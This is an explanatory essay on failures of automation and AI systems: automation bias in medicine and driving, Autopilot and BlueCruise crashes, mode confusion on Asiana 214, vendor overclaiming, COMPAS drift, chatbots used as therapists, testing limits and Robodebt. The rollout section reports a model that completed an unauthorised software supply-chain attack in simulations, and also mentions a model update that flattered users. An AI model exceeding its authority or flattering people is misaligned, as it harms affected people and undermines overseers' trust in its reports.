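Missing advice and wrong advice may need different remedies, because a person who receives no warning has nothing to check. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) therefore tests them separately, at the automation's first failure after a long run of correct performance. It associates missing advice with complacency and wrong advice with automation bias.

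Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make it harder to doubt. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received correct advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included checking its output.

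The trial shows that even trained doctors who are free to ignore advice do worse when it is wrong than when it is right. It had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to automation bias. Some doctors given wrong advice may have found the three cases hard and lacked the help that the others got.

### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents take actions through tools over several steps, so their users become supervisors. A coding agent may ask permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

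That approval rate doesn't show whether users supervised carefully or not at all. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who approves 930 requests may have rejected all ten harmful ones or approved all ten. To measure the quality of supervision, researchers would have to know which requests were harmful, or plant some harmful ones and count how many of them users approve.

Experienced users also supervise differently. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible use of limited attention if they notice problems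 in time to stop the agent. The figures don't show whether they catch more errors this way.

### Losing the skill to do without

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned before automation, which the next generation would lack. A study of colonoscopies suggests that some decline in skill can happen much sooner. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video.

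Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for detecting polyps during colonoscopy. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, when they used the software for some patients but not others, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without it. The difference is six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

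This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the decline. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over more than 2,000 examinations. If the software did cause the decline, the doctors may have got used to waiting for it to mark a spot, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

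### The few seconds of a handoff

A handoff is the transfer of a task between an automated system and a person. In a car, it usually begins with an alert. The driver then has to look up and work out the car's speed, its position and what the surrounding vehicles are doing. After that, the driver decides whether to brake, steer or carry on, and then acts.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator needed to take back control from the automation at 70 miles per hour. The median time after a request was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. The slowest handoffs took more than 20 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 143 metres in 4.6 seconds and 190 metres in 6.1.

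There was no emergency in that experiment, so the drivers could take their time. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds across 129 studies, many of which involved an urgent hazard. Even after taking the wheel, though, a driver may not yet be driving well. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering.

These times are measured from the alert, so they apply only when the car can recognise that it needs help. From October 2024 to March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ran a preliminary investigation of FSD, a Tesla driver-assistance system. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the problem was that FSD failed to detect that poor visibility had degraded it and to warn the driver appropriately. Without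 a warning, the driver has to notice the hazard before the handoff can begin.

Drivers can also fail to intervene when they are watching the road. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people drive on a test track with highly reliable driving assistance that didn't react to an object in the lane. Of these drivers, 28% hit the object even though they were looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

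### Crashes with Autopilot and BlueCruise

Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are partial automation systems. They steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 crashes. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

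These drivers had passed Autopilot's attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use very freely. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off its steering when the driver overrode it, while the other systems the agency tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed. The agency criticised the name "Autopilot" as well. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 to add better controls. The agency then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem.

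Of the 956 crashes, the investigators attributed 165 to another vehicle, could not classify 131, and found that 81 were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it was not fully engaged. The review can't show whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. It is much better evidence that many drivers were not supervising the car.

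In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, but he testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and ordered it to pay $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

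In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot had misled the driver about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both accounts of the cause could be true, and the jury's 33% is only a share of legal responsibility.

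Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise in early 2024 are more informative because the system has a camera that watches the driver's eyes. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane at 74.7 miles per hour, killing the stopped car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45 when it hit two stationary cars, killing both of their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor the Ford itself braked or steered before the impact.

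The camera system issued a distraction alert only if the driver looked away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. At its speed, the San Antonio car would cover 167 metres in that time. A brief glance at the road also reset the timer. If a one-second glance was enough, a driver could look at the navigation screen for four seconds, glance up for one, and repeat this indefinitely, spending 24 of every 30 seconds looking away without an alert. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which awards safety ratings, expects an alert after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any 30. It also requires a two-second look at the road to reset the timer.

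In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone, which she may have held near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB found that the camera system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it.

The cars were least able to help in these conditions. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles it has never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect current versions of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react reliably to a stationary car at night and at that speed. After months of uneventful trips in which the car slowed down for traffic, a driver could easily have assumed that it would slow down for a stopped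 car too.

The NTSB nevertheless named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and linked that failure to overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, and Ford's failure to connect its speed-limit system properly to BlueCruise as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash.

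### Mode confusion

Some supervisors are watching the system but misunderstand what it is doing. Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which state an automated system is in or what it will do next. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) explains why it became more common as aircraft became more automated. The same control can have different effects in different modes, and a system with many modes can also change modes without a direct command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude. Pilots then have to track changes they did not ask for, often from a short label on a display.

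Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot could mistake which automated functions were on, a problem called mode confusion. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA identified 111 crashes in which the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident or without realising. Of the 55 that investigators examined most closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off. Tesla issued a recall partly to reduce this confusion.

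The best-documented case is Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft's autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, is conventional software rather than AI, but supervising it poses the same problem.

The plane was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change". The autopilot's target altitude was still 3,000 feet, above the plane, so the system began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, this switched the autothrottle to "hold", which leaves the levers where they are and does not control the speed.

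The pilot believed the autothrottle would maintain the approach speed of 137 knots. The word "HOLD" appeared on the display, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The engines stayed at idle and the speed kept falling. At about 200 feet, at least one of the crew realised the plane was too low and too slow. The crew did not try to abort the landing until the plane was below 100 feet, and by then it could no longer climb away. Its speed was about 103 knots shortly before the impact.

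In its 2014 report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's mishandling of the descent, unintended deactivation of speed control, inadequate monitoring of speed and delay in aborting the approach. The contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, inadequate descriptions of both in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, and crew fatigue. The NTSB recommended that Asiana's pilots do more manual flying and that a better low-speed warning be investigated.

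### Does "complacency" just blame the operator?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, object that words such as "complacency" replace one label with another. If investigators call a crew complacent because the crew didn't notice its speed dropping, and then cite complacency to explain why, their explanation is circular and no evidence could refute it.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that missing a failure is not evidence of complacency. A supervisor with ten gauges who can read only one at a time should look less often at those that rarely show a problem. Even someone who divided their attention perfectly would therefore sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable gauge failed. To establish complacency, researchers have to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy required.

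*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that designers tend to treat variation in human behaviour as a liability, though training, procedures and automation would rarely work unless people adapted them to circumstances. Accident databases probably understate this contribution, because errors that operators correct seldom lead to incidents.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that situational awareness, workload and trust are measurable and predict performance in controlled experiments. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came close to running the test that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. They gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant and recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants checked. Participants checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little.

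The reply works for experiments, where researchers know what an adequate check would have involved. It is weaker for accidents, because investigators rarely know where the operator was looking. The San Antonio crash is an exception, since the car's camera recorded the driver's gaze. Even there, inattention explains only part of the crash, because it doesn't explain why Ford's design allowed so many glances away from the road.

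The choice of explanation can affect whether the operator faces criminal charges. Prosecutors charged the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The Philadelphia driver was also charged, with homicide while driving under the influence, and that case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

### What has reduced these errors

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects teams as well as individuals. Adding a second or third supervisor therefore offers less protection than one might expect, as in the Asiana cockpit, which had three pilots.

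Periodically handing the task back to the operator works better. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants take over the engine gauges for ten minutes mid-session, and the participants noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a benchmark finding that any theory of complacency should explain. Taking over also gives operators some practice, although ten minutes of routine work won't prepare anyone for an emergency.

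Experiencing failures during training also helps. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, participants who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. They still didn't check everything. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often in real use to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

For written or on-screen advice, designers can make people think before they see the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made participants wait for an AI's recommendation, request it, or decide for themselves first. The 199 participants followed fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. A company that uses such designs could therefore lose customers to a more convenient product.

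The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the automated system and it kept to the lane less precisely. This only works if drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel, so hands-free systems depend on the driver-monitoring camera instead.

Asking people to make fewer decisions may also leave them more attention for the important ones. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a restricted environment, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The company did not show that people examined the remaining requests more carefully, but the sandbox limits the damage Claude Code can do even if they don't.

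Even a fully attentive supervisor cannot handle a failure that develops faster than a person can understand it. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, for failures that unfold within a few seconds. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

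## How do exaggerated claims and unvalidated uses lead to failures?

People who supervise an AI system often get their first idea of what it can do from its seller. Exaggerated claims help sell the system, and a buyer who believes them may see no reason to test it. Staff then use the system on more people or in more situations than the evidence covers, and they check its output less because they expect it to work. Raji and colleagues classed exaggerated claims of this kind as communication failures. Buyers and users can also use a system beyond what it was tested for without the seller's encouragement.

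### Intended use and validated purpose

The intended use of a product is what its maker offers it for. US medical device rules treat a seller's advertisements as evidence of intended use, and the EU's AI Act includes sales material in its definition of "intended purpose". The validated purpose is the use, users and conditions for which somebody has shown that the system works. If a scanner has been shown to find guns reliably on adults at a stadium, that does not validate it for finding knives in schoolbags, even if the brochure mentions both.

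An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, which can include types of road, speed, weather and time of day. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering was intended for highways with controlled access, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, as George McGee did before the Key Largo crash. A domain describes only what the designers planned for, so the manufacturer still has to show that the system works within it.

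### Four claims and the evidence behind them

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals to recommend cancer treatments. In 2018 an IBM senior vice president said that Watson had taken in all the patient data of Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre that trained it. Internal presentations from the previous summer contradicted this, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented patients. They used 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer.

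IBM's main evidence was how often Watson agreed with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined studies of this agreement. In the seven with complete data, the doctors' choice was one of Watson's "recommended" treatments for 55% of 1,738 patients. For another 29%, Watson listed the doctors' choice only "for consideration". Counting both as agreement gives 84%. Neither figure shows whether patients lived longer. Andrew Norden, the IBM executive who gave the internal presentations, warned that the company's agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

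Evolv Technologies sold schools a walk-through scanner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Evolv had claimed the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a knife past the scanners at Proctor High School and stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC, and more than nine according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. According to a repost of the BBC's report by MyJoyOnline, the scanner had missed 42% of large knives in an earlier test. That test had only 24 walk-throughs, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

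After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity and got a false alarm rate of 50%. If that means half of everyone screened, a school with 1,000 students would have to search 500 of them unnecessarily every morning, so the scanner would save little labour. Evolv's November 2024 settlement with the FTC bans misleading claims about detection and lets some schools cancel their contracts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv says the FTC objected to past marketing and did not challenge the product's core efficacy.

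Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious invented statements, of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general's office said its investigation had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" (Fierce Healthcare, *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). Pieces denied this and any wrongdoing. The 2024 settlement carried no fine and included no corrected error rate, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the claim was. But for five years, Pieces has to disclose what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them (Orrick, *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement*, 2024).

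In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for systems that need constant supervision. Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not drive autonomously when Tesla made these claims and still cannot.

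Tesla had argued that it repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car and that "capability" referred to what future software would do (Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024)). It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. It sued to overturn the ruling that month (heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

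### Why buyers don't find out

Testing an AI system before buying it can keep exaggerated claims from leading to failure. Doctors at Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, compared Watson's advice with their own, found that they agreed in only about 33% of cases, and dropped the project. The low agreement could mean that Watson was wrong or that Danish doctors treat cancer differently from doctors in New York, and either was a good reason not to buy it.

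A hospital in the Mongolian capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the suggestions of IBM's Watson nearly 100% of the time, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Watson may well have improved on what general doctors could offer there. But the hospitals that gain most from such a product are also the least able to test it, because without oncologists they can't easily recognise a bad recommendation.

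After the stabbing, Utica's school district investigated and learned that the scanner "was not designed to detect knives". Its acting superintendent, Brian Nolan, told Education Week (2023) that the system might stop someone with a bomb or a rifle, but that high school students who carry a weapon usually carry a knife. The district could probably have found the problem in a morning by carrying different knives through the scanner. Evolv says it has always encouraged customers to run independent tests. Public warnings don't always deter buyers. Baltimore's public schools signed a $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was investigating its marketing (Government Technology).

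Ordinary buyers cannot check some claims themselves. If a reviewer finds no severe errors in *n* summaries, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To confirm a rate below 1 in 100,000, a hospital would have to read 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. The duty to disclose the calculation is useful because a buyer can at least ask how many summaries the company checked and who decided what counted as severe.

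Buyers may also have their own reasons to believe a claim, or to act as if they do. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that Watson was useless for most cases, and that the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and in the hope that it would improve. A hospital that wants to advertise its AI has little reason to run a test that the AI might fail.

### Did the claim cause the harm?

A regulator can usually act against a misleading claim without showing that it injured anyone, so the rulings and settlements are better evidence about the claims than about their effects. STAT found no mention of harmed patients in IBM's documents. The documents' most alarming example is a recommendation to give a man with severe bleeding a drug that can cause fatal haemorrhage, but Memorial Sloan Kettering believes it came from a system test rather than a real patient's treatment.

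To show that a claim caused harm, one has to show that the buyer or user relied on it and would otherwise have done something safer. Evolv's claim was a cause of the Utica stabbing if the district would otherwise have bought ordinary metal detectors, which would probably have reacted to a large knife, but not if it would have had no screening, because the knife would have got in anyway. The district had spent about $4 million on the Evolv system, which suggests that it was determined to have some screening. It installed metal detectors at the high school after the stabbing, at a cost of $250,000 according to The Intercept (2023). Htoo has sued Evolv for misrepresenting its technology, and the company broadly denies his allegations (Good Morning America).

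Two studies suggest that names like Tesla's "Autopilot" lead people to trust a system more. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems, telling them only the names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Some may have been thinking of news stories about Tesla. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided that problem in 2020 by inventing names. It introduced 90 people to the same system, either calling it "AutonoDrive" and emphasizing its abilities or calling it "DriveAssist" and emphasizing its limits, and the "AutonoDrive" group expected more of it. These studies make it likely that marketing adds to overreliance in general. They can't show that it did so in a particular crash, because a court would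 need evidence about what that driver believed.

### Overclaiming, honest error and drift

A company overclaims if it says more than its evidence supports and knows this or ought to. If a claim is false but the company's evidence did support it, the company made an honest error. Epic's first figures for its sepsis model may be an honest error, since they were accurate under the company's own definition of sepsis. Telling the two apart requires finding out what the company knew at the time. IBM executives had seen Norden's presentations months before they publicly praised Watson's training data, so it is hard to believe that they made an honest error.

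Drift occurs when users extend a product to purposes its maker never validated. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), built it to help corrections departments decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. In that use, a mistaken score might lead to unnecessary appointments. Judges began to see the same scores in pre-sentencing reports, where a mistake can add months in prison. A sentence also has to reflect the seriousness of the crime, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure.

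In 2013 a Wisconsin judge cited COMPAS when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS had not been developed for sentencing and that Wisconsin had not yet validated it on its own population. The court still allowed judges to consider the scores if they received written warnings about these limits and didn't use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It upheld the sentence because the judge had said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

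Another Wisconsin judge, by contrast, indicated that a COMPAS score had probably lengthened a sentence. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reports that Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, had agreed to a plea deal for a year in jail. The judge saw his high COMPAS score, rejected the deal and gave him two years in prison. Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, later testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing. The judge then reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without the score, so by his own estimate it had added six months. Judges may be wrong about what influenced them, and Loomis's judge had a reason to defend his sentence, but few AI incidents include such a direct statement of what would have happened without the system.

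When an AI system comes to be used in ways that were never validated, its maker has usually played some part. Brennan also testified that he had wanted to stay away from the courts at first but had gradually softened. A company that knows about an unvalidated use, profits from it and does nothing to stop it bears some responsibility for the result, even if it never advertised that use.

### Chatbots as therapists

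The use of a general chatbot can drift quickly, because a user can change its purpose by typing a different question. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That October, it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

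Evidence for one chatbot doesn't carry over to another. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, or to a waiting list. After four weeks, the Therabot users' symptoms had improved more. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial supports supervised use of Therabot by similar adults. Moore and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models and chatbots presented as therapists, and found that some missed hints of suicidal intent and supplied the information requested. Developers have since replaced many of those models, and the newer ones may respond better, but they would need testing too.

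In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet authorised any mental health devices based on generative AI when its advisers discussed them that November. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and has prohibited AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

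The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use, so a company that offers a chatbot for general conversation can largely stay outside the rules for medical devices, however people use it. Companies can also use their terms to dispute liability. In November 2025, responding to a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's consent. Such terms can narrow a product's stated use without changing how people actually use it.

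### Can a general-purpose model have a validated purpose?

Developers of large language models can fairly object that validating a system for a particular use suits their products poorly. The same model can translate, write programs and discuss grief, so it has no single purpose, and no company could test every use in advance.

One response is to have the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, validate each use separately. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge summaries can compare a few hundred drafts with the patients' records, which the model's developer can't do. The AI Act takes a similar approach, under which a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use, such as selecting job applicants, is to take on the legal duties of a provider. Deployers have the relevant data, but smaller ones may be no better equipped to test a system than Utica's schools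 were.

The reply also fails when there is no separate deployer. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help is using the developer's product directly, so only the developer can run a test. Developers can't foresee every use, but they can see from their own data which uses are common, and validate or restrict those. Restriction can also do harm, since a chatbot that refuses to talk about distress may turn away people who have nobody else to ask.

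Developers can also test for faults that matter in many uses, such as flattery or invented facts. A model that fails such a test is a poor choice for therapy, but passing isn't enough to show that it's a good one. The objection rules out a single certificate for the whole model, but a company should still have evidence for any particular use that it advertises or knows a million people a week have already adopted.

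## Why are systems released widely before they are adequately tested?

Developers who test a system for a particular use still have to decide when they have tested enough. A few thousand successful tests rule out only fairly frequent failures, and a popular product can reach millions of people within days, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still affect many users. Governments and companies also release systems despite problems they already know about, and more testing would not prevent those releases.

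### What a clean test can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.1%. At ten million uses a day, that could mean up to 10,000 failures daily. To lower that limit to ten a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. Strictly speaking, a developer who changes the system also has to start counting again, because the earlier tests were of a different version. The rule also explains why a hospital can hardly check an error rate as low as the one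 Pieces advertised.

The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, describes a test of whether the model would exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. The model did so in 0% of cases. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute ran different simulations with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of those runs, the model completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs rely on, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Both figures can be right because the tests put the model in different situations.

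### Releasing in stages

In a staged rollout, developers release a system to gradually larger groups and check how it is doing before each expansion. They might start with 1% of users, decide in advance which results would stop the release, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses of a product that people use ten million times a day. A release to everyone would cause about 100 failures a day. A release limited to 1% of that volume would cause about one a day, with a 95% chance of at least one within three days. The company could then discover the fault after about three failures instead of 300, if somebody recognises the first ones.

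Gradual introduction matters more for software than for people because every copy of the software has the same faults. If 1,000 driverless cars each fail on one day in 1,000, and their failures are independent, about one car fails each day. If they all fail in the same rare weather, none fail on 999 days out of 1,000 and all of them fail on the other day. The average is the same, but a fleet with a shared fault is much harder to test, because running all 1,000 cars for one day reveals no more about the weather problem than running one car.

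A rollout can also be too quick to reveal some problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, reached everyone within about a day. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, "over the coming days", to all paying users. A few days may be enough to notice crashes or refusals, but not the effects of months of bad advice. Small groups also can't reveal problems that appear only at large scale, such as the queue of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

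Developers cannot undo some releases. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, so that it could run more safety tests. Its chief executive said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI released the model the following month.

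### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim supposed overpayments of social security benefits. It relied on simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, and its main flaw could be seen from its design alone. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. But the benefits people were entitled to depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

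Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, she seems to have received A$425 too much in each of 13 fortnights. The scheme would demand that she repay A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

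Officials had previously asked employers for wage records when figures didn't match. Robodebt instead made recipients disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. That made each case cheap to process, and by late 2016 reviews had grown from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

The legal problem came up before the launch. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, an internal minute of June 2014 described the scheme's essential features without identifying legislation as a barrier. The Department of Social Services then sought its own legal advice and was told in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". A February 2015 brief to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, also said the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards indicated that no new legislation was needed. A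 Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, later found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

The 2015–16 budget included expected savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from Robodebt and related measures, so anyone who later wanted to stop the scheme would also have had to explain a budget shortfall. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued until 2019 even though tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging and oversight agencies held several inquiries. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised.

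The government claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people based on averaging, and collected A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the commission's report, which calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

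In November 2020, the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Claimants appealed in 2024 because the inquiry had uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* reports a further payment of up to A$73.5 million for costs. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 claimants will share the compensation, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. Repayments, interest and the second settlement add up to about A$1.4 billion, so the larger figure presumably includes debts that the government cancelled before collecting.

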